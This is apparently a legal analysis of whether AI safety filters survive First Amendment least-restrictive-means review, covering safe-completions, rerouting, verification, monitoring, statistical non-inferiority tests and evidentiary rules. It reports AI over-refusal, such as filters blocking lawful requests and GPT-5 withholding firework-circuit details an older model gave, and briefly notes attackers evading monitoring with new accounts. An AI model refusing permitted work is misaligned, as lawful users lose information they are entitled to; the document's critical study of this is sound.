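A model can leave out only the dangerous part of an answer instead of refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. During training, each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is *h* × *s*. A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little, so the model gets the most reward by helping as much as the policy allows.

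Yuan and colleagues tested this method against ordinary refusal training in two models that were otherwise built the same way. Outside reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90 percent of the partial-answer model's replies safe, against 87 percent of the refusal model's. They found the partial-answer model's reply more helpful 53 percent of the time and the refusal model's 30 percent of the time, and the rest were ties. This is unusually good evidence for a less restrictive alternative because the study measured safety and helpfulness on the same prompts.

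This evidence is still not enough for a legal comparison. In a larger test of about 9,000 prompts, with answers graded by an AI model, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for benign and dual-use ones. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and general safety advice scores 2, so a politer refusal can raise the score without giving lawful users any more of the information they wanted. In the same test, malicious prompts about illicit activity drew slightly more unsafe answers, although Yuan and colleagues think the added failures were mostly minor.

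Partial answers can even increase the burden on speech. In an example from the paper, a user asks for the specifications of a circuit that would ignite fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's older o3 model, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, answered in full because the request showed no harmful intent. GPT-5 withheld the numbers and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. If the user runs licensed firework displays, the newer method blocked lawful speech that the older one allowed.

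Some later work, such as *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps the refusal boundary where it is but makes refusals offer explanations and constructive alternatives. Users may find this more pleasant, but those who needed the refused information still don't get it.

### Rerouting to a weaker model

Anthropic tests the same model with and without some of its filters, so the scores give a rough measure of how much rerouting reduces performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9 percent. If the filters caused the whole gap, they prevented the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise have completed.

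How much a filter reduces a model's performance depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a science test and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. That gap is well within the margin of error Anthropic gave for the same test in September. But on a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened, so on those tasks the filter was no better for the user than a block.

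Harm prevention needs a separate test, because a rerouted attacker still receives an answer. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that its classifiers kept the model from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. But the company ran that test in a mode that blocked requests instead of passing them to the weaker model, so a lawyer can't use the result to show that rerouting, which burdens users less, prevents as much harm. The right test would measure what attackers achieve with the weaker model's help. That model may also have its own filters. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 passes some higher-risk requests to a still weaker model and blocks others outright.

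### Verified access for professionals

Some lawful requests are dangerous only if the wrong person makes them, so a developer can relax the filter for people it has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, offers security professionals three levels of access. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and meet security requirements. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days.

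Verification leaves out many lawful users. Individuals can apply for only one of the three levels and need a paid plan. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it and the US government jointly review applicants for the highest level. If a law required such a program, government involvement in deciding who may receive information would raise its own constitutional problems.

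Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 4,000 requests a month. Professionals who would qualify for verification send 1,000 of them, and half of those 1,000 come from people who apply. Verification then restores 500 requests and leaves 3,500 blocked. Applicants also wait much longer than a library patron who asks for a filter to be switched off, although one approval covers all their later work.

An identity check also burdens privacy, which neither axis measures. Borowski, writing about the German Federal Constitutional Court, proposes extending the usual analysis to cover alternatives that interfere with other rights or with the rights of other people. A court that considered only speech would overstate the case for identity checks. A court would also need to know how often approved users misuse their access.

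### Monitoring, suspension and penalties

A developer could answer more requests, watch for misuse and suspend offenders. This blocks fewer lawful requests at first, but how much harm it prevents depends on how many steps it takes to cause the harm.

Suppose monitoring has an independent 5 percent chance of catching a misuser after each request. An attacker who needs 100 requests would finish undetected about 0.6 percent of the time. Someone who needs one request to make a fake nude of a classmate would succeed undetected 95 percent of the time, and suspending the account afterwards can't undo the harm. Monitoring is therefore a plausible alternative to filtering for long cyberattacks but a weak one for images. The 0.6 percent figure holds only if the attacker can't open a new account.

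Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic introduced a default 30-day data retention period for its most capable models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Penalties on users who do harm block no requests. They work best against people whom the police can identify and who have something to lose. They do little to stop a foreign hacking group, an attacker who expects to die or, as Minnesota points out, anyone whose victims can't identify them.

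A challenger can propose combining less restrictive measures. If a narrow filter stops 85 percent of harmful attempts and monitoring stops half of the rest, the two together stop 92.5 percent. Proving that each measure is inadequate alone therefore does not rule out the combination.

### How close is "at least as effective"?

No test can prove that two filters are exactly equally effective. Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to know whether a new drug works as well as an old one that has more side effects, so they use a non-inferiority trial. Before the trial starts, they choose a margin, Δ, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. The new drug passes if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in effectiveness (new minus old) lies above −Δ.

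For filters, the side effect is blocked lawful speech. Let *h* be the share of harmful attempts that a filter stops. With a margin of zero, an alternative exactly as effective as the required filter would pass only about one time in 40, because its measured *h* would have to exceed the required filter's by more than chance usually produces.

A drug company must prove that its new drug is good enough, but under strict scrutiny the burden of proof is reversed, and the government must prove that the less restrictive alternative is not good enough.

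| Interval for *h*(B) − *h*(A) | What the test shows | Result under strict scrutiny, if B blocks less lawful speech |
|---|---|---|
| All above −Δ | B is effective enough | The law fails |
| All below −Δ | B is less effective | The law survives this comparison |
| Includes −Δ | Neither | The law fails for lack of proof |

Read literally, *Ashcroft* sets the margin Δ at zero. A challenger could cite *Brown*'s remark about marginal percentage points to argue for a small positive margin. In medicine, a common approach is to set the margin so that a new drug preserves a fixed share of the old drug's benefit. If the required filter cuts attackers' success rate from 86 to 6 percent, preserving 95 percent of that 80-point benefit gives a margin of four points. For nerve agents, a court might insist on preserving 99 percent, which gives a margin of 0.8 points.

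The two sides should agree on the margin before anyone sees the results. They also need attacks hard enough to get past some filters, because a poor filter will seem as good as an excellent one if both stop every attack. They should compare each new alternative with the original filter rather than its latest replacement, because five successive replacements that each lose two points would together lose ten.

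### Three invented filters

Suppose a tester runs three filters on the same 50,000 lawful requests and 2,000 harmful attempts. The parentheses give 95 percent intervals.

| Filter | Lawful requests blocked | Harmful attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80% (0.72–0.88) | 90.0% (88.7–91.3) |
| B | 0.30% (0.25–0.35) | 92.0% (90.8–93.2) |
| C | 0.20% (0.16–0.24) | 90.8% (89.5–92.1) |

If the law requires A, it fails. B blocks less than half as many lawful requests, and the interval for its advantage in stopping harm runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points. The separate intervals for A and B overlap slightly in the last column, which might lead a lawyer to call the result a tie. The interval for the difference is the one that matters. (These calculations treat the filters' results as independent. Matching the results attempt by attempt would usually narrow the interval.)

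If the law requires B, the case is harder. C clearly blocks fewer lawful requests, but at stopping harm it could be anywhere from 2.9 points worse than B to 0.5 points better. Whether the margin is zero or two points, the test can't show whether C is as effective as B. The state would lose under strict scrutiny because it has not proved that C is less effective. If the challenger had the burden of proof, as a drug company does, the state would win on the same data.

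With more testing, the outcome could depend on the choice of margin. If there were 15,000 harmful attempts and the success rates stayed the same, the interval would run from 0.6 to 1.8 points worse. On a literal reading of *Ashcroft*, the law would survive because the state would have proved that C is less effective, but under a two-point margin it would fail because C would be effective enough.

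The tester should also repeat the comparison with attackers who adapt to each filter. A fixed set of attempts may overstate how well a filter works if its designers anticipated those attempts when they trained it.

### The same filters under intermediate scrutiny

Under intermediate scrutiny, the state doesn't have to choose the best filter. The comparison could also include filter D, which blocks only 0.05 percent of lawful requests but stops 85 percent of harmful attempts.

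| Law requires | Alternative | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Law fails | Law is in danger if B is already in use |
| B | C | State loses for lack of proof | Law probably survives |
| B | D | Law survives | Unclear |

In the first row, B would count as a proven alternative under *McCullen* if another company already used it. In the second row, C would save one lawful request in 1,000, which a court might not consider substantial.

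The last row shows that strict scrutiny is not always harder for the state to pass against a particular alternative. Strict scrutiny eliminates D because it is less effective. *McCullen* would require the state to show that D would fail, because D blocks only a sixth as many lawful requests as B. Stopping 85 percent of attempts might count as failure if the requests are for a biological weapon, but not if they are for an insulting cartoon. The state could answer, citing *Ward*, that D would serve its interest less effectively.

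### Can a judge always imagine something milder?

Justice Blackmun worried in a 1979 ballot case that any judge with some imagination could think of a slightly less restrictive alternative in almost any situation, and so find a reason to strike the law down. AI filters seem especially vulnerable to this objection, because a developer can always add one more exception to a list of blocked topics.

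The case suggests comparing a restriction with a milder one already in use. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Illinois State Board of Elections v. Socialist Workers Party*, Illinois required new parties and independent candidates to collect more signatures for the Chicago ballot than for a statewide one. The milder rule was the one Illinois already applied to the whole state. Rehnquist, who agreed with the result, thought the disparity made no sense and needed no elaborate analysis.

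A court could likewise require that a proposed filter already be in use on a comparable service and have faced the same test as the required one. It could also set a minimum for how many more lawful requests the proposed filter must allow, just as Δ sets a maximum loss of protection, so that trivial exceptions would not count.

### Developers who can't afford the best filter

A large company can retrain its model and hire experts to attack it, while a start-up may have only a keyword list. A state could argue that the best filter isn't available to most of the companies it regulates, so the filter's existence shouldn't defeat the law.

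This argument may hurt the state more than it helps. In the Pennsylvania case, the internet providers' lack of precise tools counted against the law. If small developers can comply only by blocking thousands of lawful requests, that blocking is also part of the law's burden.

The state could exempt small companies, but attackers might move to them, and a court might then call the law underinclusive. It would be better for the state to offer every company a free, well-tested filter. Without such a filter, the law might be narrowly tailored for Anthropic but not for a start-up, which would suit an as-applied challenge.

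### Filters that change every few months

The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* calls Fable 5 with its classifiers a "moving target" because Anthropic can adjust them at any time. A statute requiring the filters used at the model's June 2026 launch would have forced Anthropic to keep blocking many requests that it no longer considered dangerous by September.

A filter may also need to become broader as models become more capable. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons, but it widened the filter for Fable 5 because the new model could help more with real scientific work. An older model's narrow filter may therefore not work as a less restrictive alternative for a newer model.

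Legislatures can reduce this problem by specifying how well a filter must perform instead of how it must work, and by requiring a new comparison for each major model. But if the performance standard covers only the harm a filter misses, a company could meet it by refusing nearly everything.

### Comparing harm with lost speech

Another objection is that harm and lost speech share no unit, so no calculation can show that a filter prevents enough harm to justify the speech it blocks. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* discusses the best-known attempt to solve this problem, the "weight formula" of the German legal theorist Robert Alexy. In a simple version, a judge grades the lost speech and the prevented harm as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), then multiplies each grade by the reliability of the evidence for it (1, ½ or ¼). If a filter certainly causes a moderate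 loss of speech and plausibly prevents a serious harm, the loss scores 2 × 1 = 2 and the harm scores 4 × ½ = 2, a tie. Grading the lost speech as light instead would favor the filter, so the result depends on the judge's grades.

The least-restrictive-means test does not always require deciding how many lawful requests may be blocked to prevent one attack. Filter B is better than filter A regardless of that number, because B prevents more harm and blocks less speech. That judgment is needed only when one filter prevents more harm and the other blocks less speech, as with B and D.

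Even then, nobody has to put a dollar value on blocked lawful requests or stopped harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 lawful requests and 1,000 harmful ones a month. Filter B blocks 2,500 more lawful requests than filter D and stops 70 more harmful ones, or about 36 lawful requests for each extra harmful one. A legislature can decide whether it would accept blocking that many lawful requests to stop one attempt to make a nerve agent, and whether it would do so to stop one insulting cartoon.

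In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argues that social media platforms can't treat each post as a right that overrides everything else, because they must balance speech against other interests and will always make mistakes. She argues that they should instead ask which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. Her example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020. Automated enforcement hampered volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers, while some scammers' advertisements still got through. Facebook had to trade off speed, accuracy, and over- or under-enforcement, so the ban can't be judged by either mistake alone.

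Douek developed the argument in a later article, criticizing the usual picture of content moderation as outdated and too focused on high-profile decisions about single posts. Klonick (2023) replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that this picture was only about five years old.

Under Douek's approach, a wrongful refusal does not by itself prove an AI filter unlawful, and companies have a reason to publish both error rates. The approach fits intermediate scrutiny better than strict scrutiny. Douek might accept a filter that wrongly blocks 0.3 percent of lawful requests as reasonable, given the harm it prevents. Under strict scrutiny, a law requiring that filter would still fail if another filter prevented as much harm and wrongly blocked only 0.2 percent.

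## Would these measurements stand up in a United States court?

A measurement like the comparison of filters B and C can help decide a case only if the judge admits it and then believes it. In federal court, admission depends mainly on Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony.

### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

Under Rule 702, a qualified expert may testify if the side calling the expert shows that four conditions are more likely than not met: the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

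The words "more likely than not" were added in 2023. Furman (2026) explains in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions about how much weight testimony deserved, not whether to admit it. The standard applies to the method and its use, so a judge can admit an estimate without being convinced it is correct.

Federal judges assess reliability using the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which are whether the method is testable, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this inquiry to experts who rely on technical skill or experience, such as security testers, and let judges choose the factors that suit the case. State courts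 have their own rules, and some ask mainly about general acceptance.

A judge usually decides a constitutional challenge to a law without a jury. Many appeals courts let such a judge admit doubtful expert evidence and decide later how much weight to give it. The judge is therefore more likely to discount a flawed filter study than to exclude it, as the court in the library-filter trial discounted hand-picked lists of websites.

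### Applying the factors to three kinds of evidence

The three kinds of evidence are production audits, refusal benchmarks, and red-team reports. In a production audit, people label a random sample of a company's real traffic.

**Testability.** A benchmark is the easiest to test, because an opponent can send the same prompts to the same model and grade the replies again. An opponent can recheck an audit only if the company kept the requests, answers and labels. A red team that found a jailbreak can demonstrate it. A failure to find one is harder to test, because a second team that also fails may lack the same skill as the first.

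An audit is weakest on outside review, because the traffic is confidential and outside researchers usually can't check the labels. A court may also distrust a study that a company's lawyers ordered. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges gave weight to whether experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit. A figure that a developer calculated to improve its product, before anyone sued, may therefore be more persuasive. Researchers usually publish benchmarks, but a reviewer at a machine-learning conference is unlikely to check whether each prompt asks for protected speech. Red-team reports often leave out the successful attacks because publishing them would help attackers.

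**Error rate.** Courts applying *Daubert* consider the error rate of the expert's method, not the filter's. An expert can precisely measure how often a very inaccurate filter makes mistakes. A well-designed audit does best on this factor because its confidence interval can include both sampling error and labelling mistakes. A benchmark's grading errors are also measurable, but nobody knows how far its score is from the refusal rate in ordinary use.

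Red-team reports are weakest here because they seldom estimate how often a competent team misses a weakness. One partial remedy is capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals and software engineers have used to estimate undiscovered bugs. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and another, working independently, finds 15, 10 of which the first team also found. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, and both teams will tend to miss the hard ones.

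An audit can use well-established standards from survey research. A benchmark has fixed prompts, but laboratories choose their own system prompts and definitions of a refusal. Red-teaming varies even more, because testers don't agree on what makes a jailbreak universal.

Specialists can accept a method for one purpose and reject it for another. Researchers widely use benchmarks to compare models, but OpenAI warns that its own safety benchmarks don't represent average traffic, and an opposing lawyer would quote that warning. Security specialists accept red-teaming as a way to find weaknesses, but not necessarily as a way to estimate how many attacks a filter prevents. An audit relies on random sampling, which statisticians accept everywhere, but sorting AI requests by whether the Constitution protects them is new.

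A benchmark is most open to challenge under Rule 702's last requirement, that the expert apply the method reliably to the facts of the case. An expert can state as fact that a model refused a third of 141 protein-research prompts. If the expert concludes from this that the model refuses a third of biologists' lawful requests, the opponent can ask the judge to exclude that conclusion and keep the test result.

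Courts generally don't let experts testify about what the law is, and whether speech is protected is a legal question for the judge. If lawyers auditing a filter label 700 of 1,000 blocked requests "protected", the state may object that they have taken over the judge's job. It would be safer to ask the labellers factual questions, such as whether an edited image shows the inner thigh, whether the person depicted consented, or whether an answer gives steps that a novice could follow. The judge could then decide which combinations of answers count as protected speech, and the expert could calculate the share of blocked requests that were protected.

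### When an AI model did the grading

An expert who uses an AI model to label requests already has to show that the model is reliable. In an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap only when a non-expert testifies about an AI's output. In a filter case, that witness could be an employee who prints a dashboard showing that a grading model put the share of wrongful refusals at 0.05 percent.

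Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close that gap. The version the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025 applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Furman reports that most commenters found this term too broad. In May 2026 the advisory committee rewrote the proposal to cover only artificial intelligence. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, but the other side would always have to receive reasonable notice.

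The draft's explanatory note lists what a judge would consider, and several items would be difficult for the graders used in filter studies.

| What the judge would consider | Difficulty for an AI grader |
|---|---|
| Validation in circumstances similar to the case | A grader checked on chatbot refusals may be poor at judging edited photographs |
| Whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output | The provider may have withdrawn the model, as happened to two of RefusalBench's judges |
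| Evaluation by independent bodies | A developer may use its own unreleased model to grade its own filter |
| The opponent's access to the system | The developer may not license the grader to outsiders |

Under the note, a judge should usually find a model unreliable if nobody can explain it, but an expert can overcome this by describing how the model was trained and presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. In a filter case, the calibration set can serve as the validation study, and the expert should offer the corrected estimate as evidence rather than the grader's raw count.

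Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May, the advisory committee decided not to seek another round of comments yet, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* reports that the committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was necessary. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

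One reason for hesitation is a shortage of examples. A witness in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026) searched for cases in which someone offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert, and had found none as of January. But Furman notes that other commenters, including the ACLU, think the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

The gap also affects the filter's own logs. xAI could offer a log simply as a record that Grok blocked 2,000 edits. But if Minnesota offers the same log to show that 2,000 users asked for unlawful images, it is relying on the filter's judgment about what the images were. That use is much closer to expert opinion, and a court should require evidence of how often the filter is wrong. Bellin would treat AI statements like these as hearsay, which courts exclude unless an exception applies.

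### The fight over ChatGPT logs

A party can get data from its opponent through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant evidence if the burden is proportionate. In the Minnesota case, the state could ask xAI for its records of refused edits. If a group of users challenged a filter mandate and the AI company was not a party, the users would have to subpoena the company.

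*The New York Times v. OpenAI* is the best guide to how a court might handle such a demand. It is a copyright case, one of 16 combined in a federal court in New York, but the plaintiffs wanted the same kind of evidence, a large sample of users' questions to a chatbot and its answers. On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs after removing information that identified users. She refused to reconsider the next month. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that the company had not shown how users' privacy was at risk under these conditions.

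OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected the offer and that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. One reason was that logs without the plaintiffs' content could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

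The same reasoning should apply to filters. A company that searches its own traffic and hands over only the refusals it considers wrong has already applied its own reference standard. The opponent also needs the refusals the company considers correct and a sample of the requests the filter allowed.

Wang relied on three privacy safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting who may see the evidence and how they may use it. A filter case might need a far smaller sample. If a filter blocks 0.05 percent of requests, 20 million requests would include about 10,000 blocks, and labelling 1,000 of them would give a reasonably narrow interval.

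Blocked requests are often more sensitive than ordinary ones, because people ask chatbots about suicide, drugs and sex. Removing identifying details can destroy information that the experts labelling the requests need. Minnesota's ban covers only images of identifiable people, so an expert who receives photographs with blurred faces can't tell whether the ban applies. The experts would probably have to examine the originals on a secure computer and take away only their labels.

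OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* calls the demand for conversations an invasion of users' privacy, though the company says it has complied with the order. The users weren't parties to the dispute, and most could not have known whether their conversations were in the sample.

In March, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In her short order, she promised a fuller explanation later. Such logs are valuable because once a filter is running, the answers users receive no longer show what the model would have produced without it. A party challenging a filter mandate would need logs from before the law for the same reason.

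Those logs may no longer exist. In July, the news organizations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These are allegations, and *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond. A company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but by then it may have deleted older ones under an ordinary 30-day retention policy. A challenger who expects to sue over a new law should therefore ask the company in writing, before the law takes effect, to preserve its logs.

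Discovery on this scale is also expensive. O'Brien and Noveck report that the Times had spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies. A group of biologists or artists could not afford that, which is another reason to ask for a small random sample.

### Trade secrets and neutral experts

An AI company may object to disclosing how its filter works because it is a trade secret. Federal courts don't treat trade secrets as absolutely privileged. A judge can order disclosure but restrict it, for example to outside lawyers and experts who don't work for competitors. Security is a more serious objection, because if the filter's rules leaked, attackers could use them to get past it.

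The opponent often doesn't need those rules. An expert can measure a false-positive rate from the requests and the filter's decisions, without knowing how the filter works internally. Thresholds, training data and internal tests become important when the dispute is whether the company could have built a more precise filter. Using a rival's filter as a less restrictive alternative is harder, because the rival isn't part of the lawsuit and has good reasons to keep its test results from a competitor.

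A company that relies on its own figures in court has a weak case for keeping the underlying data secret. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a retained expert's report must include the facts or data that the expert considered, and a judge can exclude the expert's testimony if the report omits them. xAI could decline to quantify its refusals, but if its expert testified to a percentage, Minnesota would be entitled to the data behind it.

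A judge can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Both sides may question the expert, and in a civil case they usually share the cost. Judges rarely appoint such experts, but in a well-known example from the 1990s, a federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists to review the evidence. In a filter case, a neutral expert could hold the original requests, draw the sample, and run both sides' filters without revealing users' identities or the filters' rules to either side.

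A judge might mistakenly treat every choice the neutral expert makes as neutral. The choice of reference standard, which changed the result eightfold in an earlier example, is partly a legal decision. Before the expert starts labelling, the judge should either choose the standard or ask for results under several.

### An early injunction and a full trial

A party seeking a preliminary injunction often has only weeks to prepare. The Supreme Court accepted in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that procedures at this stage are less formal, and the evidence less complete, than at trial. Judges commonly rely on written declarations, including material that would be inadmissible at trial. A court may therefore consider a published benchmark or an employee's summary of a filter's logs at this stage but exclude it later.

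In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the burdens of proof at the preliminary injunction stage follow those at trial. If a state would have to prove at trial that a milder measure is less effective, it must show at the preliminary stage that it is likely to prove this.

A company could produce a modest but useful audit in that time. If lawyers examined 300 randomly chosen blocked requests and found 240 lawful, the 95 percent interval for the false discovery rate would be about 75 to 84 percent. Anyone bringing a facial challenge has particular reason to prepare an audit, because *Moody* required courts to compare a law's lawful and unlawful applications even at the preliminary injunction stage.

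Findings made at this stage don't bind the court at trial, where the other side can challenge every label. Summary judgment comes between this stage and trial, and lets a judge decide the case without a trial if the parties don't genuinely dispute any important fact. Two admissible but conflicting measurements of the same filter would often be enough to require a trial.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, and the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). After a wait that long, the evidence for an injunction may describe a filter that no longer exists.

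### Facts about the parties and general facts

Lawyers distinguish adjudicative facts from legislative facts. Adjudicative facts concern the parties, such as how many lawful edits xAI refused in Minnesota in September. Legislative facts, such as whether any current filter can reliably tell a consensual nude from a nonconsensual one, are general and help a court or legislature decide what the law should be.

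The difference affects how evidence reaches the judge. Parties normally prove adjudicative facts with witnesses and documents that the other side can challenge. Legislative facts can also come from a statute's findings, from briefs by outside groups, or from a judge's own reading. In *Brown*, the violent video games case, Justice Breyer attached long lists of psychological studies to his dissent, and no lawyer had cross-examined the researchers about most of them.

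A refusal benchmark that would fail under Rule 702 could therefore still influence an appeal if an advocacy group described it in a brief. An appeals court may also reconsider a general fact more freely than a trial judge's finding about the parties. Each side thus has a reason to present its general claims about filters to the trial judge, with an expert who can answer questions. If one side waits for the appeal, its study may go unchallenged, but the other side's will too.

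Legislatures don't have to follow Rule 702 either, so a state may rely on a benchmark or a red-team report when it passes a filter mandate, even if no judge would admit that evidence as expert testimony. The level of scrutiny would then determine how far a court defers to the legislature's reading of the evidence.

Some facts can be of either kind. A company's false-positive rate is a fact about that company in an as-applied challenge. In a facial challenge, the more important question is whether any workable filter would make similar mistakes, and one company's audit isn't enough to answer it. The challenger would need comparable audits of several companies, or an expert who could explain why the errors are unavoidable.

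### Practices most likely to survive

The study most likely to survive cross-examination would be a production audit with these features.

| Practice | Attack it answers |
|---|---|
| A protocol fixed in advance | The expert chose the definitions after seeing which gave the best number |
| Random samples of real traffic | The expert picked unusual requests that few people make |
| Labels by blinded lawyers or subject experts, with their agreement reported | The labellers knew which answer would help their side, or were guessing |
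| Frozen versions of the model and filter | The expert tested a different product from the one in dispute |
| Confidence intervals | The difference could be chance |
| Disclosure of all runs, including unfavourable ones | The expert ran many tests and reported the best |
| Replication by the other side | The court has only the expert's word for it |

The protocol should specify the population, the dates, the sample size, what counts as a block, the questions for the labellers and, if two filters are being compared, the margin of effectiveness. Giving the protocol to the other side before labelling starts makes it harder for them to object to the design later.

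Simple agreement between labellers can look better than it is. Suppose two lawyers label the same 1,000 blocked requests, each calls 80 percent lawful, and they agree on 900. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

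Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. The expert should also describe the 100 disputed requests, because a judge may find that most of them depend on one unsettled legal question.

Freezing a version means keeping a working copy of the model, the filter, the system prompt and the settings, so that both sides can rerun the same requests. If the company changes its filter before trial, the expert can test the new filter on the same sample and report both results.

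If an expert runs ten independent tests of a filter that has no real defect, and each has a 5 percent chance of suggesting one, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will. Full disclosure of the tests is therefore important, but it is hard to get because discovery rules generally protect the work of experts whom a party consults but doesn't call to testify. A company could hire one expert, dislike the result, and hire another without telling anyone. To prevent this, the judge should order or the parties should agree at the outset that each side will disclose every test it runs on the shared sample.

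To test whether the labels can be replicated, the other side's experts should receive the sample and relabel a random part of it without seeing the original labels. Suppose the first team found 80 percent of the 1,000 blocked requests lawful, and the experts relabel 200 of them. If they find 78 percent lawful, the remaining dispute is mostly about the law. If they find 40 percent, the judge can look at the individual requests on which the two teams disagreed.

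## What do regulators ask about filter errors?

Regulators mostly ask companies about the harm their filters miss. The European Union also makes online platforms publish how often their automated moderation is wrong, but platforms usually measure this against their own rules. This duty probably doesn't cover a chatbot's refusals. Neither Britain's regulator nor the main American AI laws appear to require a company to count the lawful requests it blocks.

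### Proportionality and filters in Europe

European courts ask whether a restriction on speech is proportionate. Under the test described by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, a measure must be suited to its goal, be the least onerous of the suitable options, and have disadvantages that are not disproportionate to its aims. The second requirement resembles the least-restrictive-means test, but the third goes further. A filter would pass the American test, as *Ashcroft* describes it, if no less restrictive alternative would be as effective, yet it could fail in Europe if it blocked too much lawful speech for the harm it prevented.

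A Belgian court ordered an internet provider to examine all its customers' traffic, at its own expense and with no time limit, and stop them from sharing copyrighted files. In *Scarlet Extended v SABAM* (2011), the CJEU ruled out such orders, partly because the filter might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content. Copyright exceptions differ between EU countries, so the same upload could be lawful in one and unlawful in another. The CJEU reached the same result for a social network in *SABAM v Netlog* (2012). Nobody had measured a filter's error rate in either case, and the court relied partly on the risk that lawful communications would be blocked.

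In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU considered a directive that makes content-sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make "best efforts" to prevent them. The EU's institutions argued that the legislature was not responsible for any loss of speech. The court disagreed, because nobody at the hearing could name a practicable alternative to automatic filters. An American company that blames its filter's errors on the threat of liability would probably need more evidence than the lack of a known alternative.

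Poland proposed a milder law, under which platforms would seek licences and remove infringing uploads after a complaint. The CJEU accepted that this would burden speech less but found that it would protect copyright less effectively. The court cited no figures for either system. Under *Ashcroft*, the government would have had to prove that the milder law was less effective.

The CJEU upheld the directive because of its safeguards. The directive is stricter about false positives than about missed infringements, because platforms need only make their best efforts to block infringing uploads but must ensure that lawful ones stay available. The court also repeated the rule from *Scarlet* and *Netlog* that a filter must adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content.

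That rule would forbid every filter if read literally, since all filters make mistakes. But the judges must have expected some errors, because they also relied on users' right to complain and have a person review a wrongful block. The Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, had written that the false-positive rate should be as low as possible and that platforms should not use a tool whose rate is significant, but the judgment sets no such limit.

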